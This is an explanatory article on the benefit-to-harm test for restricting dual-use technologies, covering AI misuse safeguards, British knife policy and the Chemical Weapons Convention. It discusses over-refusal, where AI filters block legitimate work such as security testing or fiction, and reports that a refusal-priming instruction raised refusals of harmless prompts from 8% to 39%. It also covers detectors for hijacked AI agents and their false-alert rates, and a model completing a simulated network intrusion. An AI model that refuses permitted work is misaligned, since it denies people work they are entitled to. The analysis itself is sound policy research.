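# Benefit-to-harm balance as a test for restricting general-purpose technologies

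## What the test asks and what it is used to decide

The benefit-to-harm balance is a proposed test for deciding when a government or a company should restrict a technology that people use for both good and bad purposes. Nearly every household cooks with a kitchen knife, for example, and a very small number of people kill with one. In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales, which have a population of about 61 million, recorded 522 homicides, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Killers used a knife or other sharp instrument in 205 of them, and a kitchen knife in 95. The full harm is larger because homicide counts leave out woundings and robberies, but hardly anyone would conclude that a country should do without kitchen knives.

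Under the test, whether to restrict a technology should depend on how the harm people do with it compares with the benefit people get from it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung and Hazell of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, develops a version for artificial intelligence. It calls the underlying problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because nearly every measure that stops bad uses also gets in the way of good ones.

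The test applies to general-purpose technologies, which many different people put to many different uses, so the maker cannot know what any one buyer will do with them. Knife manufacturers are in this position, and so are developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Someone who asks such a model how to break into a computer network may be a thief or a security tester working for the network's owner, and both can type the same words.

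Misuse is the intentional use of a technology to cause harm, so it excludes accidents. For some technologies this makes a large difference. Drivers kill far more people by accident than on purpose, so counting only misuse leaves out most of the deaths they cause. What counts as harm also depends on values. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge this and try to keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful.

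*Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris 2016) traces two senses of "dual-use". In export law, the term describes goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The European Commission and the US government both define it roughly this way, as a property of the item itself. Biologists and their regulators use the term more broadly, for the dilemma that the same technique can serve human welfare or bioterrorism depending on who uses it, so the user's purpose matters as much as the item. A kitchen knife is dual-use in this broad sense, though it would not be on an export-control list. The test requires the broad sense. The export-law sense matters mostly for encryption, which governments long treated as a military good.

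### The technology and the restriction

People who argue about the test often treat two different comparisons as one. The first is whether the technology's use does more good than its misuse does harm. The second is whether a particular restriction prevents more harm than it destroys benefit. Anderljung and Hazell express each comparison as a ratio and multiply the two ratios.

A current British dispute shows why they need separating. Under the plan in the Home Office's *World leading licensing scheme for knife sellers* (2026), every business and private individual who sells knives would need a licence. Licences would last about three years, fees would cover the scheme's cost, and the police could revoke the licence of any seller who broke the rules. When the government first consulted on the idea, the trade association BHETA (2026) warned of substantial cost and paperwork for honest suppliers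 of kitchen knives, cutlery and garden tools. After the announcement, the former police officer Adler (2026) objected in *Knife licensing will do nothing to stop violent crime* that such policies penalise the law-abiding while offenders carry on. The three disagree about what a licence would achieve and whom it would burden, but none disputes the value of kitchen knives.

The homicide figures are relevant to that disagreement but cannot settle it. Of the 522 homicides in the ONS count, 294 happened in or around homes, and licensing shops does nothing about knives already there. The Home Office has a better case for licensing the online sellers it says it is targeting. Ronan Kanda was sixteen when an attacker killed him with a ninja sword from an online seller. But such deaths are few (the ONS recorded 22 teenagers killed with sharp instruments in the year to March 2025, down from 54 the year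 before), and every knife seller would bear the cost of licensing. Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on how many of the knives criminals use come from sellers whom a licence would stop.

A technology can be plainly beneficial and still merit some restriction. Software for discovering drugs is a good example. In 2021 two researchers altered one such program, MegaSyn, so that it rewarded molecules it predicted to be toxic instead of penalising them. Running on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours, including some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. These were predictions, and a poisoner would still have to make and spread the substance. Anderljung and Hazell nonetheless think the case justifies a restriction. They suggest that developers could keep such programs on their own servers, block results above some level of toxicity, and let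 researchers who work on antidotes apply for an exemption. This would preserve almost all of the medical benefit. A determined person could still build a similar program, since MegaSyn's makers relied on public data and software, so the measure would reduce the number of people able to do this, but not to zero.

The opposite case, a technology that does more harm than good, is easier in one respect. Anderljung and Hazell mention DeepNude, an app that used AI to remove the clothing from photographs of people. A blunt restriction on such a tool loses nothing, because there is no benefit to protect. But a restriction may still do little good. In September 2024 the British government banned "zombie-style" knives, large fantasy blades with almost no household use, in England and Wales. Yet in the year to March 2024, according to BBC News' *Majority of teen homicide victims killed by blade, says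 ONS*, kitchen knives accounted for 42% of knife homicides, machetes for 7% and combat or military-style knives for 5%. Leaving aside the 17% of cases where the weapon was not identified, even a ban that removed every machete and combat knife would have reached only about one killing in eight, and some of those killers would have used a kitchen knife instead.

Bans on recreational drugs show that a restriction can fail by removing much of the benefit while leaving a great deal of the harm. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews historical attempts to ban technologies and observes that, after decades of enforcement, people still make and take banned drugs almost everywhere, while scientific research on the same substances fell drastically. The bans deterred scientists more than traffickers because scientists work in the open, need grants and obey the law, while traffickers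 were already breaking it.

Sandberg concludes from his cases that bans tend to hold when a technology needs large, costly and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, and the bans appear to have worked mainly because there was so little demand. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they badly want it, and when many parties have a say. His examples are not a statistical sample, so these are rules of thumb, but they are enough to show that the harm a technology does differs from the harm a rule can remove.

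### The range of restrictions

A restriction is any rule or technical measure that limits who can obtain a technology, what it can do, or where and how people may use it. Legislators write some restrictions, and manufacturers build others into their products.

| Measure | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may make, sell or own the item | Zombie-style knives in England and Wales |
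| Licence | Only licence holders may sell, buy or operate it | The planned scheme for British knife sellers |
| User check | The supplier verifies who the customer is | Age checks on online knife sales; an AI developer that compares its customers with a list of known scammers |
| Limit on place or purpose | The item works, or is lawful, only in certain places or for certain ends | Geofences, virtual boundaries that make a consumer drone stop and hover |
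| Filter | The product blocks particular requests or results | An image generator that rejects prompts for sexual pictures |
| Tracing | The supplier keeps a way to link an act to a person | Watermarks in AI-written text; reports to the police of bulk knife purchases |
| Punishment | A court penalises the offender afterwards | Up to ten years in a US prison for breaking into a computer network |

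The drone, AI and hacking examples come from Anderljung and Hazell. Regulators often combine several measures on one object. Five days after the knife announcement, the Home Office's *Consultation document* (2026) on crossbows put forward a licensing scheme, a ban on sales and a ban on broadhead arrows. Sellers of kitchen knives face a licence but no ban. The test would predict roughly this difference, since few people use crossbows in daily life.

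### From capability to response

Restrictions also differ in when they act. Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a sequence they call the Misuse Chain. A person acquires the capability to do harm and misuses it, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. A measure can act on the capability, on the harm as it spreads, or on the offender and the victim afterwards.

Fake pornographic images of real people illustrate the steps. Anderljung and Hazell explain in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that, at the capability stage, a developer can block its image generator from producing sexual pictures and withhold the model's parameters so that users cannot remove the block. To mitigate the harm once someone has made an image, a social media company can detect it and stop it from circulating. At the response stage, the developer closes the offender's account, prosecutors bring a case, and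 the victim gets whatever remedy the law provides. Rules at this stage can also change the behaviour of people who did nothing wrong. US law lets a cardholder dispute fraudulent charges above $50, so banks bear most of the loss and have a reason to invest in security.

Early measures tend to be blunter than late ones because the people who apply them know less. A shopkeeper can learn a buyer's age and little more, while a trial court has evidence of who attacked whom, with what, and often why. An AI developer deciding what a model may say is in the shopkeeper's position. A policy against any text about violence will stop some threats but also block a novelist's legitimate requests. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell described how a filter on the words of a prompt might reject "breast stroke" while letting through a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid, and they expected such filters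 to catch many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Classifiers have improved since, which helps with cases like these, but it helps much less when a thief and a security tester make identical requests.

There are exceptions. A developer adds a watermark at the capability stage, yet it places almost no burden on honest users and helps at later stages, since a platform can then recognise the output and an investigator may be able to trace it. Developers can also watch for accounts that repeatedly produce suspect material, which is better evidence about a user than any single request.

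Late measures also have a serious weakness, because someone has usually been hurt already. That may be tolerable when a credit card number is stolen, but not when a nuclear weapon is used. Since defence against nuclear weapons is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, states try to keep the capability itself from spreading. Generalising from such cases, Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting a capability makes most sense when later measures would not be enough, when the potential harm is very large, and when there is a targeted way to restrict the capability. They do not require all three at once. Their argument also leaves room for strengthening defences without restricting anyone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes several measures against misuse, including models that refuse harmful requests, access for vetted users only, and using AI to harden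 society's defences so that serious harm stays difficult even for someone who has AI to help.

An attacker usually needs several capabilities together, so a restriction can target whichever one legitimate users would miss least. A toxin's design is useless without the ingredients, which is why export controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention focus more on chemicals than on information about them. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), which updates the argument, gives the newer example of efforts to screen synthetic DNA orders, prompted by worry about AI-assisted bioweapons.

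### Why compare older technologies

Chemicals, firearms, encryption, drones and gene synthesis have all been restricted for longer than frontier models, and each makes a different part of the test hard to apply. None closely resembles an AI model. Officials can put a chemical on a list, whereas a single model can help with medicines and poisons alike. People buy firearms for their power to wound, but few uses of AI depend on a capacity to harm. Encryption software is as easy to copy as a model with published parameters, but it does only one job. A drone's maker can program it to stay away from airports, but a model's answers can be used anywhere. A gene-synthesis company can compare every order with the sequences of known pathogens. A company that runs a model on its own servers also sees every request, but those requests can be about anything. Harris, whose volume compares nuclear, biological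 and information technology, concludes that no single approach to governance suits them all.

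## How the balance is calculated for a particular restriction

Anderljung and Hazell also use the name Misuse-Use Tradeoff for the number they get by multiplying their two ratios, one for the technology and one for the restriction:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. Each total is a count multiplied by an average, so the ratio breaks into two parts:

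value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

When the ratio of average harm to average benefit is 1, the two cancel out, and above 1 the harm is larger. The ratio is tiny for kitchen knives because people cook an enormous number of meals for every stabbing. Both averages include effects on people who never use the technology. For example, if academics lose access to frontier models, they lose their research projects, and everyone else loses some understanding of what the models can do.

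The targetedness ratio is the share of the harm that a restriction removes, divided by the share of the benefit that it removes. It also has two parts:

targetedness ratio = (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The true positive rate is the chance that the restriction catches a misuse, and the false positive rate is the chance that it mistakes a legitimate use for one. The balance also depends on what happens after the restriction flags a request. Blocking the request outright takes away everything the user wanted, but a developer can respond more gently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* includes options such as giving the model an extra instruction and having a model rewrite the answer without the harmful parts. An honest user then keeps most of the value, though a dishonest one may keep some of it too.

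Anderljung and Hazell's 2023 paper defines the targetedness ratio in two conflicting ways. Its formula divides the percentage decrease in harm by the percentage decrease in the value of use, but the sentence introducing the formula inverts the fraction. The formula must be what they meant, since they want a higher number to indicate a stronger case for restriction, so anyone working from the paper should use the formula.

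### From two ratios to one rule

The arithmetic is easier to follow with letters. Let *H* be the total harm from misuse and *B* the total benefit from use, and suppose that a restriction removes a share *a* of the harm and a share *b* of the benefit. The value ratio is then *H*/*B* and the targetedness ratio is *a*/*b*. Their product is *aH*/*bB*, the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, and it is greater than 1 exactly when

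*aH* > *bB*

A restriction is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it removes. Anderljung and Hazell give no cut-off for their number and recommend only that it inform decisions, but one can be derived algebraically.

If a technology's harm is a twentieth of its benefit, a restriction can still be worthwhile, provided that the share of the harm it removes is more than twenty times the share of the benefit it removes. If the harm is larger than the benefit, even a rule that eliminated both would be worthwhile.

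The letters *a* and *b* stand for shares of harm and benefit, which can differ a lot from shares of people. Suppose 99 amateurs each do 1 unit of harm with a technology and one expert does 1,000. A filter that stops every amateur and misses the expert has a true positive rate of 99% but prevents only 9% of the harm. Because the published formula multiplies averages, it gives the right answer only if the filter is about as good at catching the worst misusers as the ordinary ones. Often the filter will be worse at catching the worst misusers, since the people who can do the most damage tend to be better at avoiding detection.

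### A worked example

An imaginary technology gives its users 1,000 units of benefit a year, while its misusers do 50 units of harm. A unit might be a million pounds. The value ratio is 0.05, so hardly anyone would want to be rid of the technology, but a regulator might still consider restricting it. A ban would end all lawful use but only half of the misuse, because some misusers would ignore it. Screening customers would remove 60% of the harm, but mistaken refusals would remove 1% of the benefit. Tracing, which lets the police link an act to a person, would deter 20% of the harm but remove 0.1% of the benefit by putting off a few customers who value their privacy.

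| Restriction | Harm prevented (*aH*) | Benefit lost (*bB*) | Targetedness ratio (*a*/*b*) | Tradeoff (*aH*/*bB*) | Net benefit (*aH* − *bB*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 25 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.025 | −975 |
| Screening | 30 | 10 | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| Tracing | 10 | 1 | 200 | 10 | 9 |

The ban fails badly, and the other two pass. With the inverted definition, the ban would score highest of the three. Tracing has a higher ratio than screening, 10 against 3, but screening has a larger net benefit, 20 units against 9. A regulator can use the ratio to decide whether a restriction is worth having, but needs the net benefit to choose between restrictions that pass.

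The ratio becomes even less useful as the loss to honest users approaches zero. An invisible watermark that causes them almost no loss has an enormous ratio even if it stops almost no misuse, and if it causes none the ratio is undefined. Some restrictions even make legitimate use more valuable. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, which would make email less useful. A spam filter may therefore have a negative *b*. This makes the ratio negative, and so meaningless as a score, but it increases the net benefit.

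Regulators can also combine measures. If screening and tracing work independently, screening leaves 20 units of harm, and tracing then removes a fifth of that, or 4 units, at a cost of about 1. Together they have a net benefit of 23, which is better than either alone but less than 29, the sum of their separate net benefits in the table. Tracing has a net benefit of 9 alone but only 3 when added to screening. So a regulator should judge a new measure against the harm that remains after existing measures.

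### Running costs and displacement

The published formula has no term for the cost of running a restriction or for what misusers do after it stops them. Anderljung and Hazell discuss both, noting that interventions can require significant funds and intrude on freedom and privacy, and that determined people will get around some of them.

A restriction that costs *C* a year to run is worthwhile when *aH* − *bB* is greater than *C*. For misuse monitoring of an AI model, the costs include computing and the delay for every user, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. If screening costs 5 units a year in the example, its net benefit falls from 20 to 15.

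A cost like this is often largely fixed, so the balance depends on scale. Suppose the technology had a tenth as many users and misusers but the screening system still cost 5. The system would prevent 3 units of harm and destroy 1 unit of benefit, for a net loss of 3, even though the ratio of harm prevented to benefit destroyed would still be 3. Anderljung and Hazell make the related argument that very large harms justify paying more up front to design a well-targeted measure.

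Displacement is misuse that a restriction blocks but that continues by other means. If a shop refuses to sell a knife to someone who then takes one from a kitchen drawer, the shop records a successful refusal but the victim is no safer. If a fraction *d* of the apparently prevented harm happens anyway, the restriction prevents only (1 − *d*)*aH*. With half the harm displaced, screening prevents 15 units instead of 30, and its net benefit is zero once the running cost of 5 is included. Displacement can also change which option is best. Leaving running costs aside, tracing would have a higher net benefit than screening if more than 55% of the prevented harm were displaced under both measures, because tracing loses much less benefit.

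Whether to include *d* depends on how *a* was measured. A comparison of injuries across the whole country before and after a rule already accounts for people who found another weapon, so *d* is needed only when *a* comes from a measure that misses them, such as a company's count of blocked orders.

Legitimate users look for substitutes too, which reduces the benefit lost. If a fraction *e* of the lost benefit comes back in this way, the full calculation is

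net benefit = (1 − *d*)*aH* − (1 − *e*)*bB* − *C*

The quantities *d* and *e* need not be equal. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer deciding whether to publish an AI model's parameters. If the developer withholds them, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal them, copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, or use a comparable foreign model. Many defenders of computer systems have small budgets and lack these options. Commey gives each group a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. In the baseline case, attackers need about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. After one year, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute, so withholding the model would hold back defenders more than the attackers it was aimed at.

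The rates are illustrative assumptions, and other assumptions reverse the result. In another of Commey's cases, attackers need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders need eight months. After a year, 18% of attackers and 78% of defenders would have one, so the restriction would hinder attackers more than defenders. Commey also separates sophisticated attackers from opportunists, who would hardly ever find a substitute by themselves. A restriction can therefore work well against opportunists but fail against sophisticated attackers, so its benefit depends heavily on which group does more of the harm.

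Displacement in the model also depends on time. If everyone eventually finds a substitute, *d* starts near zero and rises towards 1, and the restriction achieves only a delay. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can strengthen its defences. The value of the delay depends on whether people use it. Commey calculates the chance of success when selected defenders get a model before its public release. If they need two years on average to deploy their protection and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds only about 11% of the time.

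### When misusers are rare

Most general-purpose technologies have far more honest users than malicious ones. The base rate is the malicious share of all users or of all requests. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million users are malicious, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A filter that catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones would catch 99 malicious users but also flag 99,999 legitimate users. A flagged user would therefore have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being malicious.

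The general formula for that chance, known as precision, appears in *PhreshPhish* (2025), which introduces a dataset of fraudulent websites:

precision = *Rr* ÷ (*Rr* + *F*(1 − *r*))

Here *R* is the true positive rate, *F* the false positive rate and *r* the base rate. For the same filter, precision falls as *r* falls.

The filter may still be a good idea. Its true positive rate is 99 times its false positive rate whatever the base rate, and the rarity of misuse enters the calculation through the value ratio, as the number of misuses divided by the number of uses. Including precision in the targetedness ratio as well would count the rarity twice. The filter does more good than harm if the average misuser would do more than about 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked user loses. If being blocked costs an honest user £10, the average misuser would have to do a little over £10,000 of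 damage. Emptying a company's bank account would easily do that much damage, but posting insults would not.

When misuse is rare, a designer usually gains more by reducing false positives than by catching the last few misusers. In the example, a perfect true positive rate would catch one more person, while lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.9% would spare 10,000. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of harmless interactions through. If 1% of 100,000 interactions are attacks, the defence stops 900 attacks and interrupts 990 harmless interactions, so 48% of its interventions are correct. If attacks are ten times rarer, only about 8% are correct, and false positives must fall tenfold to bring that share back to roughly 48%. Another remedy is to check only interactions where a mistake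 would be serious, such as large bank transfers, because attacks are likely to make up a larger share of them.

Tests of detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests software that monitors AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector scored respectably on the standard measure of how well it ranks attacks above harmless activity. But when attacks made up 2% of cases and the detector was set to catch 80% of them, it produced 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, was about 12% when the other cases were all ordinary harmless activity and about 4% when they were all hard to tell from attacks.

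A filter's false positives mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. A filter for hacking requests will rarely block someone asking for a recipe, but it may stop a security tester every day. If the testers' work is also unusually valuable, *b* will be larger than the false positive rate suggests. Some safeguards hinder honest users without preventing any misuse. In an experiment in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an instruction that primed a model to refuse stopped no attacks, but it raised the share of 100 harmless prompts that the model refused from 8% to 39%.

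Developers can soften the effect of false positives they cannot avoid. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, describes an arrangement in which requests that automated systems flagged as suspicious hacking activity could go to GPT-5.2 instead of the model the user had chosen. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, and vetted security professionals could apply for uninterrupted access. In the formula, rerouting lowers the average effect on uses. If a rerouted user loses a tenth of what a blocked user would, then in the earlier example the average misuser need only do about 100 times as much harm as a block would do to a legitimate user, instead of 1,000 times. This assumes that rerouting hinders misusers as much as blocking does, which is true only if the fallback model is much less useful to them.

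### When restricting capabilities is justified

Anderljung and Hazell don't put numbers into their formula. They argue instead from three conditions that correspond to terms in it: inadequate alternatives, large potential harm and a targeted way to restrict the capability.

Other measures matter because they determine how much harm is left for a new restriction to remove. If police and spam filters already stop nearly all of a certain fraud, *H* is small and a restriction can achieve little. Besides nuclear weapons, Anderljung and Hazell give the example of US controls on exports of AI chips to China. The US government expected that it could do little about Chinese misuse once the chips had arrived, so it restricted the supply.

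Large harm strengthens the case for restriction in two ways. If the harm exceeds the benefit, even a restriction that destroys all of the technology's value is welcome. Examples include the undressing app DeepNude and software that strips watermarks from AI-generated images. If the harm is severe but smaller than the benefit, as with drug-discovery software that can also design poisons, the harm justifies spending more on a precise restriction.

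Targetedness is the ratio *a*/*b*, which is high for measures such as watermarks and monitoring suspect accounts. Anderljung and Hazell add that such measures often work best when their details stay secret. Drivers who know where the speed cameras are, for example, slow down only there. So *a* can fall over time as misusers learn how a restriction works.

The arithmetic also supports Anderljung and Hazell's view that the three conditions need not all hold at once. Because the terms multiply, a restriction can be justified if the harm is very large but the targeting is poor, or if the harm is modest but the targeting is good. If other measures have already removed the harm, however, even a perfectly targeted restriction is not justified.

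Anderljung and Hazell weigh benefits against harms in three examples, and the argument for restriction is strongest for toxin prediction. It is hard to protect everyone from a chemical attack, the harm could be severe, and few legitimate users need a drug-discovery program to design poisons. If the developer keeps the program on its own servers, it can also log who generated what, which might let the police act before an attack. But Anderljung and Hazell think controls outside AI probably matter more, such as requiring companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders.

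For harmful images, AI changed the number of misuses and the harm each one does. People could always fake a photograph with Photoshop, but convincing fakes took a long time and usually reached few people. Filtering the words of a prompt is a poor solution, for the reasons already described, and Anderljung and Hazell prefer measures that make later responses easier. A developer can give each copy of a model its own fingerprint, so that investigators can trace an image to the user who had that copy. It can also build a detector for the model's images and keep it on its own servers, which makes it harder for forgers to test their fakes against it.

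Capability restrictions are least useful against spear phishing. A spear phisher writes a message tailored to one person, apparently from someone the victim trusts, to get a password or other secret. The text may look just like an honest marketing email, so a model trained to refuse it would also refuse many legitimate requests, and a motivated attacker could retrain a model to write it anyway. In the terms above, *b* and *d* are both high. Anderljung and Hazell think the best measures may be at the receiving end, such as a mail system that detects when a sender's address closely resembles one in the victim's contacts. Such a system works the same way whether or not an AI wrote the message, so an attacker gains nothing by switching models.

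Of the three cases, only this one includes detection rates. OpenAI's classifier for AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, a ratio of about 3. If a restriction caught misuses and legitimate uses at rates in that ratio, and affected those it caught equally, it would be worthwhile only if the harm were more than about a third of the benefit. The actual balance would be worse, because the classifier detected AI-written text and most AI-written email is not phishing. Anderljung and Hazell conclude only that this approach may not be targeted enough.

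### Later attempts to supply the numbers

Anderljung and Hazell ended their 2023 paper by asking other researchers for empirical estimates of the tradeoff. Their 2025 revision with von Knebel keeps the same three cases. Two papers from July 2026 quantify parts of the calculation for AI models, but neither completes it.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the harm side of the balance for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average damage, once with AI and once without, then add up the differences across attack types. They scale the total by how exposed the model is, with public access through the developer's servers set to 1. Their calculation is for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, which completed a simulated 32-step intrusion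 into a company's network in 6 of 10 attempts.

They conclude that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a figure they take from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. In the notation above, *a* would have to be about 98.5% for a restriction to meet this limit.

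The result depends heavily on its inputs. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A lower estimate would allow more exposure under the same limit, so at $100 billion the 1.5% would become about 7.5%. They chose most of the other values themselves, as illustrations. The legal figure applies to a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total. Most importantly for the test, the calculation leaves out the benefit, *B*. The $1 billion limit is a ceiling on harm, and it would be the same however much the public benefited from the model.

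Commey counts the benefit of use, the burden safeguards place on honest users and the fact that a developer cannot recall published parameters. The comparison covers four policies: keeping an AI model under the developer's control, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing it with safeguards that skilled users can remove, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. Commey ran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of thirteen uncertain inputs. Publication with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, the head start in 31%, control in 18% and minimal restriction in 7%.

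These figures depend on which values Commey allowed the inputs to take, so they are not probabilities. Control was best in 8% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones. The assumed size of the benefit from publication mattered at least as much as how quickly attackers could find a substitute. Commey concludes that anyone reviewing a real release should estimate how long each group would take to find a substitute and how many people public access would newly enable. Commey also recommends measuring how much a safeguard deters misuse separately from how much it slows honest work.

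## Chemicals: sorting substances by how much lawful use they have

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 with 193 members, is probably the clearest legal example of weighing benefit against harm. Its negotiators sorted dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how easily each could serve as a weapon and how much lawful use it has, without putting numbers on harm or benefit. The strictest rules apply to the chemicals with the least lawful use. The lists include precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, collects members' declarations and sends inspectors to check them.

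The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets the criteria for three schedules. A chemical is a candidate for Schedule 1 if a state has made or used it as a weapon, if it closely resembles a listed chemical, or if it can be turned into one in a single production step. It should also have "little or no use" for the purposes the treaty permits. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that pose some risk and that industry may produce in large commercial quantities.

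Lawful use can matter more than danger in deciding which schedule a chemical goes in. Armies have used phosgene as a weapon, so on its history alone it could be in Schedule 1 with the nerve agent sarin. It is in Schedule 3 because, as the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains, manufacturers need it to make polycarbonate and polyurethane plastics. Members must take the criteria for each schedule into account, but no formula combines them, so members decide each placement by judgement and negotiation.

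### What each schedule requires

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the treaty's detailed rules, with separate pages for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sarin, a nerve agent | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes, and a precursor of mustard gas | Phosgene, used in plastics |
| National limit | 1 tonne of all such chemicals together | None | None |
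| Who declares | Every producer except laboratories making less than 100 g a year for research or medicine | Sites handling more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Sites producing more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Who faces inspection | Every declared facility | Sites handling more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Sites producing more than 200 tonnes, chosen at random |
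| Exports | Only to members, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with 30 days' notice and no re-export | Only to members | To non-members only with a certificate of end use |

In the notation of the previous section, the Schedule 1 rules remove most of the benefit (*b* is large), which is tolerable because the benefit *B* is tiny. The same rules applied to phosgene would close plastics factories, so governments mostly just keep count of it, and inspections under the treaty are light. An inspection of a phosgene plant comes with five days' warning, lasts at most 24 hours, and mainly checks that nobody there is making a Schedule 1 chemical. A thiodiglycol plant gets two days' warning and an inspection of up to four days.

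Tonnage is only a rough measure of benefit, since some chemicals are valuable in minute amounts. Saxitoxin, a natural poison in Schedule 1, is a calibration standard in tests for paralytic shellfish poisoning. Thirty days' notice is a long time for a laboratory that needs a few milligrams, so in 1999 members changed the rule to let governments notify the OPCW as late as the time of transfer for medical and diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less. The old rule had wrongly hindered legitimate use, and changing it reduced security very little. The exemption for laboratories making under 100 grams a year is a bigger concession because it frees them from declaration and inspection altogether, although the national limit of 1 tonne still applies.

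### Any toxic chemical can be a weapon

An attacker can use a chemical that isn't on a list, so the treaty also has a broader definition that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. In the OPCW's text of the treaty, every toxic chemical and precursor is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

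The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that prohibition is the default here. A chemical does not have to be on a schedule to count as a weapon, because the schedules only guide inspections. The holder needs a lawful purpose, and the amount has to make sense for it. Thiodiglycol is an ordinary dye ingredient at a textile mill, but a stock far larger than any mill could use would be evidence of another purpose.

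Chlorine shows why the definition has to be this broad. Armies used it in the First World War, and industry makes it in enormous quantities, so it seems to fit the criteria for Schedule 3, but it is on none of the lists. The Trench gives two reasons. The negotiators did not believe anyone would choose to use chlorine as a weapon again, and the world produces, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, too much for inspectors to track. A diversion of 55 tonnes would be a millionth of the annual total, which is less than the errors in the accounts.

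The negotiators were wrong about chlorine as a weapon. OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The cylinder burst about 300 metres from a hospital, injuring 35 people whom investigators identified and affecting dozens more. Under the general purpose criterion, the cylinder was a chemical weapon, although the same gas in a water-treatment works would not have been.

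That finding came more than nine years after the attack. The investigators could not compel evidence, and they got full access to Syria only after President Assad fled in December 2024. A rule based on a chemical's purpose can cover every chemical, but officials usually learn the purpose late, in this case from the victims of the attack.

### The treaty's record

The treaty has worked best on stockpiles that states declared. Workers destroyed the last declared munition, a US one, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed under its verification since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes, and NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, notes that only eight states had declared stockpiles. Weighing benefit against harm was easy for these weapons. A shell full of nerve agent has no civilian use, so destroying it costs money but gives up no lawful benefit.

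Syria is the Chemical Weapons Convention's main failure. It joined in 2013 under threat of air strikes, after a gas attack on the Damascus suburb of Eastern Ghouta that killed more than 1,000 people by the US estimate. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* reports that the government declared only part of its programme and tried to mislead inspectors. A joint UN and OPCW inquiry later attributed three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 to the government, the first within a year of joining. This looks like displacement from the weapons inspectors were removing to chlorine, which nobody could remove. The displacement was only partial, because the air force also kept using sarin.

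The penalty was slow and mild. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. They restored the rights in July 2026, after the new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In May the inspectors had found 42 undeclared aerial bombs. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), written for the Syrian state news agency, relays the OPCW director-general's statement that her teams verified the bombs' destruction in August. It was the first such verification in Syria since 2014. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that on 26 November the same agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile. The 72,304 tonnes therefore include only what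 governments declared, not everything they had.

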